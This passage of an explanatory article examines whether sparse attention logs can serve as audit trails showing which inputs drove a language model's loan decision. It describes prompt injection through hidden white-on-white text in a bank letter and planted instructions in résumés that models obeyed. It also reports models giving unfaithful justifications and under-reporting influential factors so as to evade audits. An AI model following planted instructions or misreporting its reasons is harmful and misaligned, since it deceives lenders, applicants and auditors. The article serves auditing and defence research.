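# Sparse information routing as an audit trail of which inputs drove a model's decision

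## What an audit trail of inputs would have to show

Sparse information routing designs neural networks so that information passes between parts of the input along only a few connections. In most of the networks behind today's chatbots, every part of the input can affect every later part at once. If a network keeps nearly all its connections closed, a program can record which ones were open on a given run. This record, called a route log, might serve as an audit trail, which would have to show that a decision rested on the inputs it should have and on nothing else.

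Suppose a lender gives a language model a loan file and asks for one word, "approve" or "deny". The file holds the applicant's income, existing debts, payment history, first name and postcode, and a letter from the applicant's bank, uploaded as a PDF. The lender wants the model to weigh income, debts and payment history. The first name suggests sex and often ethnicity, which are protected attributes, meaning characteristics whose use in decisions the law restricts. The postcode can act as a proxy, a permitted input that stands in for a protected attribute, where neighbourhoods differ in ethnic make-up. The bank letter contains an instruction to approve the loan, written in white type on a white page. This is prompt injection, in which an outsider puts text into a model's input to make the model follow the outsider's instructions. Some months later, an auditor wants to know which of these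 items produced the decision.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) measured the postcode problem in *Hidden in the Reasons* by giving four small open models two versions each of 8,373 real American mortgage applications. The versions differed only in the neighbourhood they described, which either had many minority residents or was mostly white with a similar relative income. Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The widest gap, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, was 20.6 percentage points (54.7% against 34.0%). The prompts left out credit scores and savings, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would with a full file.

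Documents can also contain hidden sentences. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detector for them, points out that a document with hidden instructions looks unchanged to a person, but a model may process it very differently. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) lists other ways to make the text a model receives differ from what a person sees, including web-page comments that never appear on screen and fonts whose displayed letters don't match the characters that software extracts.

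### Stated reasons and operative reasons

A model can give a fluent but false account of why it made a decision, which limits the simplest audit, asking the model. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, on loan applications with the same finances but different religious affiliations. Over 2,500 inputs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the affiliation flipped the decision, the written reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications, the reasoning treated a debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and the identical ratio as outweighed by good credit in the other. Agarwal and colleagues found that a finance-tuned model gave "credit history" as a ground for denial when the prompt contained none,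 and did so more often for minority neighbourhoods in 7 of 15 comparisons.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model computed. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. People's ratings can't establish faithfulness, since anyone who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the computation would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make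 better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct outputs, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached those outputs.

A route log has one advantage over a written rationale: the model does not compose it. But the log still may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that claims of inherent interpretability must be verified like any others, and they note that attention, the mechanism a route log records, was once considered inherently interpretable but later lost much of its credibility. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies. That makes sense for telling an applicant what mattered most, but it works poorly for enforcing a ban on using certain inputs, because an explanation that captures 99% of what moved a decision could still omit a banned input, such as the applicant's first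 name.

### How information moves through a language model

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The loan file becomes a row of positions, one per token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next in a transformer, the design modern language models build on. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. Each layer of the model in turn (GPT-3 has 96) computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. At the last position, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token, including "approve" and "deny".

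Each layer has two parts. A small network, the multilayer perceptron, processes each position separately. Many attention heads, working in parallel, take information from the residual stream at one position and write it into the stream at another. Nothing else in this design moves information between positions, so anything the first name contributes to the decision at the end of the file must travel through attention heads. This is why a route log is conceivable.

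The formula for one head comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables with one row per position, and the head computes all three from the residual stream. A row of $Q$, the query, encodes what that position is looking for. A row of $K$, the key, encodes what a position has to offer, and a row of $V$, the value, is the content that it will pass on. $K^{\top}$ is the key table turned on its side, so that $QK^{\top}$ holds one score for every pair of positions: the dot product of a query with a key. The number $d_k$ is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. For position $i$ reading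 from position $j$, this comes to

$$e_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(e_{il})},\qquad y_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the score, $\alpha_{ij}$ the weight, and $y_i$ the blend of values that the head passes on to position $i$. The sums stop at $i$ because models that generate text may only look backwards. A connection, in what follows, is one such link: position $i$ reading from position $j$ in one head of one layer.

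### Why an ordinary model leaves no usable record

Softmax attention gives every earlier position a weight above zero, rounding aside, because the exponential of any finite number is greater than zero. If the last position scores the income at 2, the postcode at 0 and the first name at −3, the weights are about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. About 0.6% of what the head passes on still comes from the first name.

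For a file of 2,000 tokens, each attention head has about two million connections, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about two billion. Because all of them are open, a log would record only that each position read from itself and every position before it.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives auditors a reason to distrust any cut-off for ignoring small attention weights. If the gap between a head's highest and lowest score is $\delta$ and the head reads $n$ positions, then at the standard softmax setting every weight lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$. All the weights must therefore shrink as the text grows, including those on the evidence that matters. The average gap was 5.69 when Google's Gemma 2B model read about 4,000 tokens of code. A head with that gap must give each position between about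 0.00008% and 7% of its weight. A threshold that suits a one-page file would discard real evidence in a long one. Small weights also add up, and *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) notes that they still let information through.

Attention is harder to trace to specific inputs in later layers. After the first layer, the position that holds the postcode also holds a little of the name that came before it, so a head in the tenth layer that reads "the postcode" reads a mixture. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, conclude that this mixing makes raw attention weights unreliable as explanations. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) also found heavy mixing, but most positions could still be traced to their original token, though less so in later layers. Mixing occurs even in trivial tasks.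 Draye and colleagues trained a four-layer model with one head per layer to add two-digit numbers, and it solved the task by spreading information about each digit across all the positions.

The alternative is to give each connection a gate, a switch that can shut it completely. Working with texts of 512 tokens, Draye and colleagues used gates to cut the open connections in a seven-billion-parameter model to 0.44% of the total, while its predictions stayed almost as good. If the same rate held for the 2,000-token loan file, about nine million of the two billion connections above would remain open. That is too many for a person to read line by line, so software would have to extract the paths, the chains of open connections that lead from an item in the file to the decision.

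"Ordinary" here means dense softmax attention, which not all current models use in every layer. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 59 model releases in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* and found growing use of hybrids. Some layers in these hybrids read only selected positions. Others compress all the preceding text into a running summary from which no single past token can be retrieved, so a log of connections between positions would be empty for those layers.

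### Three claims that need different proof

An auditor may want to verify that the decision used the permitted evidence, that the forbidden inputs did not influence it, and that the record is complete. Let $p$ stand for the permitted items in the file, $f$ for the forbidden ones, and $D(p,f)$ for the decision.

The decision used the permitted evidence if different evidence would have changed it, that is, if $D(p',f)\neq D(p,f)$ for some $p'$. One example is enough to show this, such as an auditor lowering the income, running the model again and seeing "approve" change to "deny". Failing to find an example proves much less, because evidence can be redundant. If heavy debts and a bad payment history would each have been enough for a denial, correcting only one of them doesn't change the decision, although both counted against the applicant. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that many tests of explanations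 assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is false in this example.

For the forbidden inputs, the audit trail must instead show that they had no influence, meaning that $D(p,f')=D(p,f)$ for every possible $f'$. Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee noninterference. One changed decision refutes it, but an auditor can't prove it by testing only some of the values. Fifty other first names may leave the decision unchanged, and the fifty-first might change it. The auditor has to show from the model's structure that the forbidden inputs had no path to the decision, or try every value if the list is short. A model can satisfy the equation and still sort applicants by ethnicity if the lender may use postcodes, because the postcodes then count as part of $p$.

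Completeness depends more on the logging software than on the decision. The log has to cover every head in every layer, the lender's own instructions to the model, and any reasoning the model writes before its answer, since each word it writes becomes a new position that later ones can read from. It also has to link positions to what a person sees on the page. Otherwise "position 1,412" may be the white sentence in the bank letter, and nobody will notice. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which a model reports which factors mattered and an auditor who can check only some factors picks the ones it ranked highest. The model can then avoid scrutiny by under-reporting. The paper proposes checking some factors regardless of what the report contains. An auditor who tests only the inputs listed in a route log would similarly miss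 any influential input the log left out.

### Access is not influence

An open connection establishes access, meaning that information could pass from one position to another. An input has influence if changing it would have changed the decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for AI agents, programs in which a language model calls tools and consults documents. Software can log directly that an agent used a document, but whether the outcome depended on the document must be inferred, either by replaying the run with the document changed or removed, or by tracking how its content spread. The paper separates evidential support from both access and influence, since a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. Similarly, if the hidden sentence in the bank letter changes the decision, it has influence,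 but it is still not evidence that the applicant can repay.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) shows that a model can process an input without being much influenced by it. Four language models screened 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs. Changing the candidates' names to signal race, ethnicity or Indian caste had little or no effect, but the models often followed instructions planted in the résumés. Marking the résumé text as material to assess could cut compliance from about 96% to below 6%, though one model kept following the instructions under one of the protective formats. The models processed both the names and the planted instructions, so a log of access alone would look the same for both. The result on names does not carry over to all other systems. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Black-sounding names raised interview rates by roughly three to five percentage points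 in five of the seven models they tested.

### Who wants the record

Agarwal and colleagues report that Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the two companies that buy much of America's mortgage debt, issued rules in December 2025 and April 2026 requiring lenders to document and oversee their AI systems. Applicants in most jurisdictions have a right to know why a lender turned them down, and supervisors want to know whether the stated reason actually drove the decision. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of machine-written credit explanations, starts from these two interests. A specific reason is useful to applicants because it gives them something to fix or dispute, which a denial marked "Other" does not.

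Security teams would use the log to find out whether a planted sentence reached the decision. They can already get some clues from the model's stated justification. In experiments by Roy and colleagues, new faults appeared in the justification in all 93 cases where an attack reversed a decision, compared with 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision held. Security teams can tell from these faults that something went wrong, but not which text caused it.

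The lender under examination would normally keep the log itself. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish records that are merely logged from tamper-evident records, in which any later change is detectable, and from attested records, which someone or something vouches for. They found no guarantee of either protection in the published descriptions of the agent-tracing systems they reviewed.

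## How a model is made to use few connections

Engineers can close most of a model's connections by fixing a pattern in advance, using a scoring component to select a limited number of positions to read, or training a gate for each connection. A separate method sets most of the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to zero. Fixed patterns and scoring components mainly save computing time, while research on trained gates and sparse weights aims to make models easier to understand.

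### Fixed masks

A mask is a table that marks each pair of positions as open or closed. In the simplest kind, the sliding window, each position reads only a set number of positions just before it. Other masks add connections at regular intervals or let a few positions read everything. Draye and colleagues point out that engineers design these patterns by hand, so they don't reflect what the model has learned to detect. Current models still use them in some layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), for example, describes a 40-layer model whose first two layers use sliding windows.

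A mask depends only on the positions of items in the file, so two loan files with the same layout get the same open connections whatever the applicants' names are. The pattern therefore can't reveal anything about the applicants. Logging it would add nothing, because an auditor who knows the window size and each item's position can work out the open connections without running the model. With a window of 128 tokens, the last position can't attend directly to a first name 1,900 tokens earlier, though information about the name may still reach it in steps through later layers.

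### Selecting the highest-scoring positions

Top-k selection lets each position read only the $k$ earlier positions that score highest. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, works this way. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), describes a small component, the lightning indexer, that scores every earlier position before attention runs. The score for position $i$ reading from position $j$ is

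$$I_{ij}=\sum_{h=1}^{H} w_{ih}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(q'_{ih}\cdot k'_{j}\right)$$

The indexer has $H$ small heads. It computes their queries $q'_{ih}$ and weights $w_{ih}$ from the residual stream at position $i$, and the key $k'_j$ from the residual stream at position $j$. These queries and keys are separate from those of the main attention (*AttentionIndex*, 2026). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 positions with the highest scores.

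The indexer therefore reads every earlier position, including the ones it leaves out. Even if it excludes the first name, its choice of other positions may carry information about that name. Software could log the chosen positions and their scores. All heads in a layer share one selection, so the log needs only one list per position and layer, but the list doesn't show which heads used a chosen position or how heavily.

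DeepSeek trained the indexer to predict where the model's attention would go without it. For the first 1,000 steps, it froze the rest of the model and adjusted the indexer until its scores matched the main attention weights, summed over all heads. It then turned selection on and trained both parts for another 15,000 steps. The indexer still learned only from matching attention, while the main model learned only from predicting the next token. DeepSeek found that the model did not perform substantially worse than its predecessor, and on one independent test of long documents it scored four points higher.

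This kind of sparsity removes few connections, if any, from a short file. The loan file has 2,000 tokens and the limit is 2,048, so every connection would be open. In a text of 128,000 tokens, the last position would be connected to about 1.6% of them. The limit is also the same for every position, whether that position needs one earlier token or thousands.

DeepSeek's next generation of models selects blocks of tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some layers compress each short run of tokens into one entry and then select among the entries. Other layers compress much longer runs and read all the entries. Both kinds also read the most recent tokens through a sliding window. *StreamIndex* (2026) reports that the selecting layers make one entry per four tokens and select at most 512 or 1,024 entries. The loan file would produce 500 entries, so again nothing would be left out. For a longer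 file, the log would list entries rather than tokens. Each entry blends information from up to eight neighbouring tokens, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the model had selected it for the postcode or for the words beside it.

An auditor also couldn't reliably reconstruct the selection from the scores afterwards, because some faster methods only approximate the true top $k$. *AttentionIndex* measures these methods by the share of the true top $k$ they recover. The log would therefore have to come from the software that made the decision.

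In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tried a more readable form of selection, in which the model writes down what it will read. Their software splits a long document into numbered segments of about 2,000 tokens. The model writes a tag that names, say, segment 7, and the software blocks the other segments until the model closes the tag. A tag can also select the whole document or none of it. Across 15 tasks, Google's Gemma-4-31B read 45.8% fewer tokens than usual, and its accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points.

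A person could read that log without special tools, but it would prove less than it seems to. The whole loan file would fit into one segment. The blocking also starts only when the model begins to write, after each position in the document has already read from the positions before it. Ho and colleagues suspect that the visible tokens carry some information from the blocked ones. More than 80% of the reading still took place while the whole document was open.

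### Gates that the model learns

Draye and colleagues give every connection its own gate and train the model to keep as many gates closed as possible. The "gated attention" in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next instead multiplies attention's output by learned factors between zero and one, as *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) explains. These factors can reduce an output, but they don't open or close individual connections.

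For position $i$ reading from position $j$, the model draws the gate $A_{ij}$ at random, as either one (open) or zero (closed):

$$A_{ij}\sim \mathrm{Bern}\!\left(\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\right),\qquad y_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between zero and one, and $\mathrm{Bern}$ means a coin toss that comes up "open" with that probability. The query $q_i$ and key $k_j$ are the ones the head already uses for attention, so the gates need no separate indexer. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the ordinary softmax weight. A closed gate multiplies it by exactly zero, so none of the value $v_j$ gets through.

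The head in the earlier example scores the income at 2, the postcode at 0 and the first name at −3. If its keys have length 64, the dot products before scaling are 16, 0 and −24. The gate for the income is almost certain to open, the one for the postcode has an even chance, and the one for the first name opens about four times in 100 billion. A log could record each gate exactly. If the model still draws its gates at random in use, the log must store the draws themselves, because a second run on the same file might open the postcode's gate after the first run closed it.

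The first name still has some influence when its gate is closed, because the gates act after softmax and the name's score helps set the weights of the open connections. Suppose another applicant's name scored −1 instead of −3. Its gate would still open only about once in 3,000 draws, but the weight on the income would fall from 0.876 to 0.844.

Training has to close gates without ruining the model's predictions. The expected number of open connections in a layer is the sum of the gates' probabilities, which comes to about 1.5 for the three connections above. Draye and colleagues minimise this sum over all layers, on the condition that the model's loss stays at or below a target $\tau$:

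$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CE}\le\tau$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $|A_l|$ for the number of open connections in layer $l$. The loss $\mathrm{CE}$, or cross-entropy, measures how little probability the model gave, on average, to the token that actually came next. To enforce the condition, the training procedure solves

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\,\min_\theta\Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big]+\lambda\,(\mathrm{CE}-\tau)\Big]$$

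The number $\lambda$ sets how much prediction errors count relative to open connections. When the loss is below the target, $\lambda$ falls and the pressure to close gates grows. When the loss rises above the target, $\lambda$ rises and the model can reopen connections. While the larger model was training, the loss jumped at about 100,000 steps, and the pressure eased automatically until the model recovered.

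Draye and colleagues applied the method to two models that other developers had already trained. GPT-2, with 124 million weights, had a loss of 3.48, and they set the target at 3.50. OLMo-7B, with seven billion weights, had a loss of 2.25 and a target of 2.29. Both finished within 0.01 of their targets. The rise of 0.04 allowed for OLMo-7B means that the probability given to the correct next token drops by about 4% on average. OLMo-7B largely kept its scores on a range of benchmarks. GPT-2 ended with 0.22% of its connections open and OLMo-7B with 0.44%. On a single graphics processor, training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo-7B.

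At 0.22%, most positions in most of GPT-2's heads read from nothing. Top-k selection can't produce such a model, because even $k=1$ makes every position read something in every head. Draye and colleagues add that applying a hard top-k limit to a finished model breaks its performance, whereas their penalty closes connections gradually.

The main results come from short texts, 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo-7B. In a preliminary test, Draye and colleagues also sparsified a one-billion-parameter Llama model that takes up to 8,192 tokens. With about 0.4% of its connections open, it retrieved facts hidden in long texts about as often as a dense version (91.9% against 91.8% on one test, 92.2% against 92.5% on another). OLMo-7B appears to be the largest model with gates of this kind so far. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model in the *DeepSeek-V4* report, has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than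 200 times as many as OLMo-7B, but it selects blocks instead of gating each connection.

### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues then asked whether fewer connections make a model easier to trace. They looked for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. They ran the model on a prompt and on an altered prompt that calls for a different answer. They swapped internal values between the runs to rank the heads by their effect, and counted how many of the top-ranked heads the model needed to keep 90% of its preference for the correct answer when the others were frozen.

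In the copy task, GPT-2 is given a string of letters twice, with the last letter missing the second time, and has to supply that letter. The sparse model needed 9 heads, while the original needed 61. Most of the other tasks were also simple, such as completing a sentence with a name that appeared earlier or giving a year later than one already mentioned. Across these tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had between 1.4 and 4.5 times fewer heads and between 5.4 and 97 times fewer attention edges, the links along which information passes.

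One example comes close to what an auditor would want. Given "The opposite of 'large' is", GPT-2 should answer "small". In the sparse version, five attention heads carried 80% of the effect of "large" on the answer, and all five read directly from the position of "large" and wrote to the last position. The dense version needed more than forty heads to carry the same share. Tracing such effects took minutes rather than hours in the sparse model, because the software could skip every closed connection.

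The sparse model, however, differs from the original in more than its number of connections. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2, only 40–50% were the same. For individual connections the overlap was 5–10%, against 2–5% for heads paired at random. A lender that wanted to explain its decisions with the sparse model's log would therefore have to make them with that model rather than a dense one.

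Draye and colleagues also warn that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour". A circuit that meets their 90% threshold could still leave out a banned input.

### Sparse weights

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took a different approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They removed weights and left attention between positions alone. A weight determines how strongly one number inside the network affects another, for example how much one entry of the residual stream adds to a query. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and kept fewer and fewer weights over roughly the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

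They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, in each of which the model chose between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it, replacing every other component's output with its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

The simplest circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so the last position finds the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit has 12 components and 9 nonzero weights. It does the task almost perfectly with the rest of the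 network frozen, and the full model does much worse without it.

A second circuit let Gao and colleagues predict the model's mistakes. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long nested lists. They also made it fail by adding an unmatched bracket in a comment above the list. Correctly predicting an unexpected error is better evidence for an explanation than a neat diagram is. However, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the strictest tests of faithfulness.

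Weight sparsity takes far more computing power than sparse attention. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, in both training and use, than dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors work fastest on solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. At a fixed size, a network with more zeros also predicts less well, but enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its ability and the simplicity of its circuits. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect that such models will never match the most capable ones. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both the limit on scale and the computing power required. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside dense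 ones, with learned translations between the two, but so far this has given them only partial control over two simple behaviours of a dense model.

Most of what happens inside the sparse models is still unexplained. OpenAI acknowledges this in its summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), and does not guarantee that the method will extend to more capable systems. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights from the multilayer perceptrons, had a language model write a short rule for when each one mattered, and tested the rules on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

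### Fixed wiring and changing routes

A network applies the same weights at every position of every input. A weight that is zero is therefore zero for all applicants, and an auditor could study the weights once, before the lender uses the model. But the weights don't show which items in a particular file the model used. The circuit that counts brackets has very few weights, yet its first attention head attends equally to every earlier position, so a route log for that head would show all its connections open.

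Gates and top-k selection depend on queries and keys, which the model computes afresh from each input, so the open connections can differ from one file to the next. For example, in Draye and colleagues' small model for adding two-digit numbers, trained with a penalty on open connections, the second layer looked up a carried digit only in sums that had one. An auditor would therefore need a new log for every decision. Draye and colleagues suggest combining sparse attention with sparse weights, which might give an auditor both the fixed wiring and the route for each decision, but they leave that to future work.

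## What a closed connection proves

When a gate closes, one attention head stops copying content from one position to another. But an auditor needs proof that a forbidden input could not have changed the decision by any route. Closed connections can provide that proof under certain conditions, which the learned gates described above do not meet.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference for computers that several people share. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. For the exact version, let $w$ be the sequence of commands that all the users have typed, and let $p_G(w)$ be the same sequence without the commands from group $G$. Group $G$ does not interfere with user $u$ if

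$$\mathrm{out}_u(w)=\mathrm{out}_u\big(p_G(w)\big)\quad\text{for every } w$$

where $\mathrm{out}_u(w)$ is what $u$ sees after the commands in $w$. In the loan file, changing a forbidden value takes the place of deleting commands, which gives the earlier condition $D(p,f')=D(p,f)$. Both conditions compare one run with another. A log of a single run can't establish either of them unless the model's design guarantees how the other runs would have gone.

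Nobody can check every possible sequence of commands, so Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, set out a proof that examines one command at a time. The proof uses a definition of which machine states look the same to each user. It requires that states which look the same to a user give that user the same output, that they still look the same after the same command is run in each, and that a command from someone forbidden to influence the user leaves the state looking the same to that user. If these conditions hold for each command, they hold for sequences of any length. Rushby also proved that suitable limits on which memory locations each user can read and write are enough to meet the conditions, provided the machine computes its results only from locations the user may read.

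The same reasoning works for a transformer with a fixed mask, with layers in place of commands. Before the first layer, each position's vector depends only on its own token and its place in the text. Suppose that after some layer, the vectors at position $i$ and at every position it reads in the next layer don't depend on the first name. The next layer computes the new vector at $i$ from those vectors alone, so it doesn't depend on the name either. Repeating this step up to the last layer shows that the name cannot affect the decision unless a path leads from the name to the last position. This holds for every possible name, including names no auditor has tried.

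The proof assumes that the mask stays the same whatever the name is, and that a closed connection passes on nothing. It also assumes that the files being compared are the same length, because a name that splits into three tokens instead of one pushes every later item along by two places, and the mask may then treat those items differently. Finally, it assumes that only attention moves information between positions. The state-space layers in some hybrid models do this too, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sightline*, where they proved a related theorem and checked it with the proof software Lean.

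*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (2025) applies a fixed mask of this kind to prompt injection. Every token carries a trust label, ranked from the system's instructions down through the user, tools and documents to web pages, and no position may read from a less trusted one. By the same layer-by-layer argument, less trusted text cannot affect the vectors at more trusted positions. But if the model is to use the bank letter in its answer, the answer's position must be able to read the letter, so its trust label can rank no higher than the letter's. The hidden sentence in the letter can then affect the answer too.

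A mask that keeps the first name from reaching the decision has the same effect on the decision as deleting the name from the file. The mask is more useful than deletion when the model also needs the name for something else, such as addressing a reply to the applicant.

### Counting paths

To find out whether a path exists, software has to combine the open connections of all the layers. Let $A^l$ be a table for layer $l$, with a one in row $i$ and column $j$ if any head in that layer lets position $i$ read from position $j$, and a zero otherwise. The path matrix is the product

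$$\bar{A}=(I+A^{L})\cdots(I+A^{2})(I+A^{1})$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. The identity matrix $I$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It stands for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector from one layer to the next. The entry $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the number of paths from position $j$ to position $i$.

In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) used this matrix in a model that predicts how objects in a scene will move, with one position for each object. They introduced it because one object can affect another through a third, even if no layer connects the two directly. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the same matrix to track which quantities in a physical system affect which others.

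Take a loan file cut down to four positions: a sex marker (1), a job description (2), the income (3) and the answer (4). In layer 1, the job description reads the sex marker. In layer 2, the answer reads the job description and the income. All other connections are closed. The product is then

$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{I+A^2}
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{I+A^1}
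=
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\bar{A}}
$$

The answer has no direct connection to the sex marker, since the entry in row 4, column 1 is zero in both tables on the left. In the product, that entry is 1 because one path leads from the sex marker to the answer through the job description. An auditor who searched the log only for direct connections between the two would find none and might wrongly clear the decision.

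The order of the layers also matters. If the job description and the income passed to the answer in layer 1, and the sex marker passed to the job description only in layer 2, the entry would be zero, because the answer would have received the job description before it carried any information about sex. Both models have the same three open connections, so their logs would be identical without layer numbers.

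Indirect paths also occur in trained models. When the sparse GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is", the five main connections all read from the position of "large". Draye and colleagues traced what determined the keys at that position and found features related to "opposite" as well as to "large". Information about "opposite" had already moved there, although from the five connections alone, only "large" would seem to matter.

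For a single decision, an auditor needs only the last row of the matrix, which software can find by working backwards from the last position. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) made a similar simplification for video-game agents in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*. They added a final layer that gathers all the positions into one output, and counted the paths that end there.

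Under noninterference, as Rushby explains, a rule that A must not interfere with C also forbids A to affect C through B. If the sex marker may change the job description, and the job description may change the decision, then the lender has allowed the sex marker to affect the decision. To permit both of those connections and still forbid the sex marker from affecting the decision, the lender must split the job description's position into two parts that don't exchange information, one that receives from the sex marker and one that feeds the decision.

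### Gates that depend on the input they close off

A learned gate violates the proof's first requirement, that the mask stay the same whatever the forbidden input is. The gate for position $i$ reading from position $j$ depends on the key $k_j$, which the model computes from the content at $j$. Suppose the answer's gate to the sex marker closes for "F" and opens for "M". A woman's log would show the connection closed, but the decision may still depend on her sex, because the gate would have opened if the marker had been "M".

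It seems that an auditor could solve this by checking that no path exists for either value. With more than one layer, even that is not enough. Suppose the gates in the four-position model behave as follows, while the answer reads the income in both cases:

| Sex marker | Layer 1: job description reads sex marker | Layer 2: answer reads job description | Path from sex marker to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
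| M | no | yes | none |
| F | yes | no | none |

The gate in layer 2 can behave this way because it depends on the vector at the job description, and for "F" that vector received information from the sex marker in layer 1. Both path matrices have a zero in row 4, column 1. But the model uses the job description only if the applicant is a man, so a woman's application could fail where an otherwise identical one from a man succeeds.

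Horsch and colleagues explain that each gate in the first layer depends only on the two positions it connects. From the second layer on, a gate depends on whatever information the earlier layers have brought to those positions. They compute the gates from queries and keys separate from those used in the main attention, but these too come from the content of the two positions.

Computer security had a similar problem with the tables that record who may read what. According to Rushby, two rules in Bell and La Padula's well-known model for military systems let secret information escape. The model controlled the flow of information through files and other listed objects, but not through the permission tables, so someone could pass on information by changing the permissions. In a sparse transformer, the gates act as the permission table, and the transformer rewrites that table for every file it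 processes.

A route log could include the gates' own inputs by recording a connection wherever the model computed a gate. But the model computes a gate for every earlier position in every head, so the log would show each position connected to all earlier ones, as in a dense model. The log can still prove that a forbidden input had no effect if the set of open connections is the same for every value of that input and contains no path from it to the decision, and if the mask blocks all information through closed connections. For a sex marker with two or three possible values, an auditor could run the model on each and compare the logs. Comparing the decisions would be simpler and would show directly whether the marker changed them. Neither method works for first names, because there are too many to try.

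### The leak through the softmax

A closed gate can also fail the second requirement, that it pass on nothing at all. The gates that Draye and colleagues use act after the softmax, so a closed position's score still affects the other weights. Written out in full, their formula is

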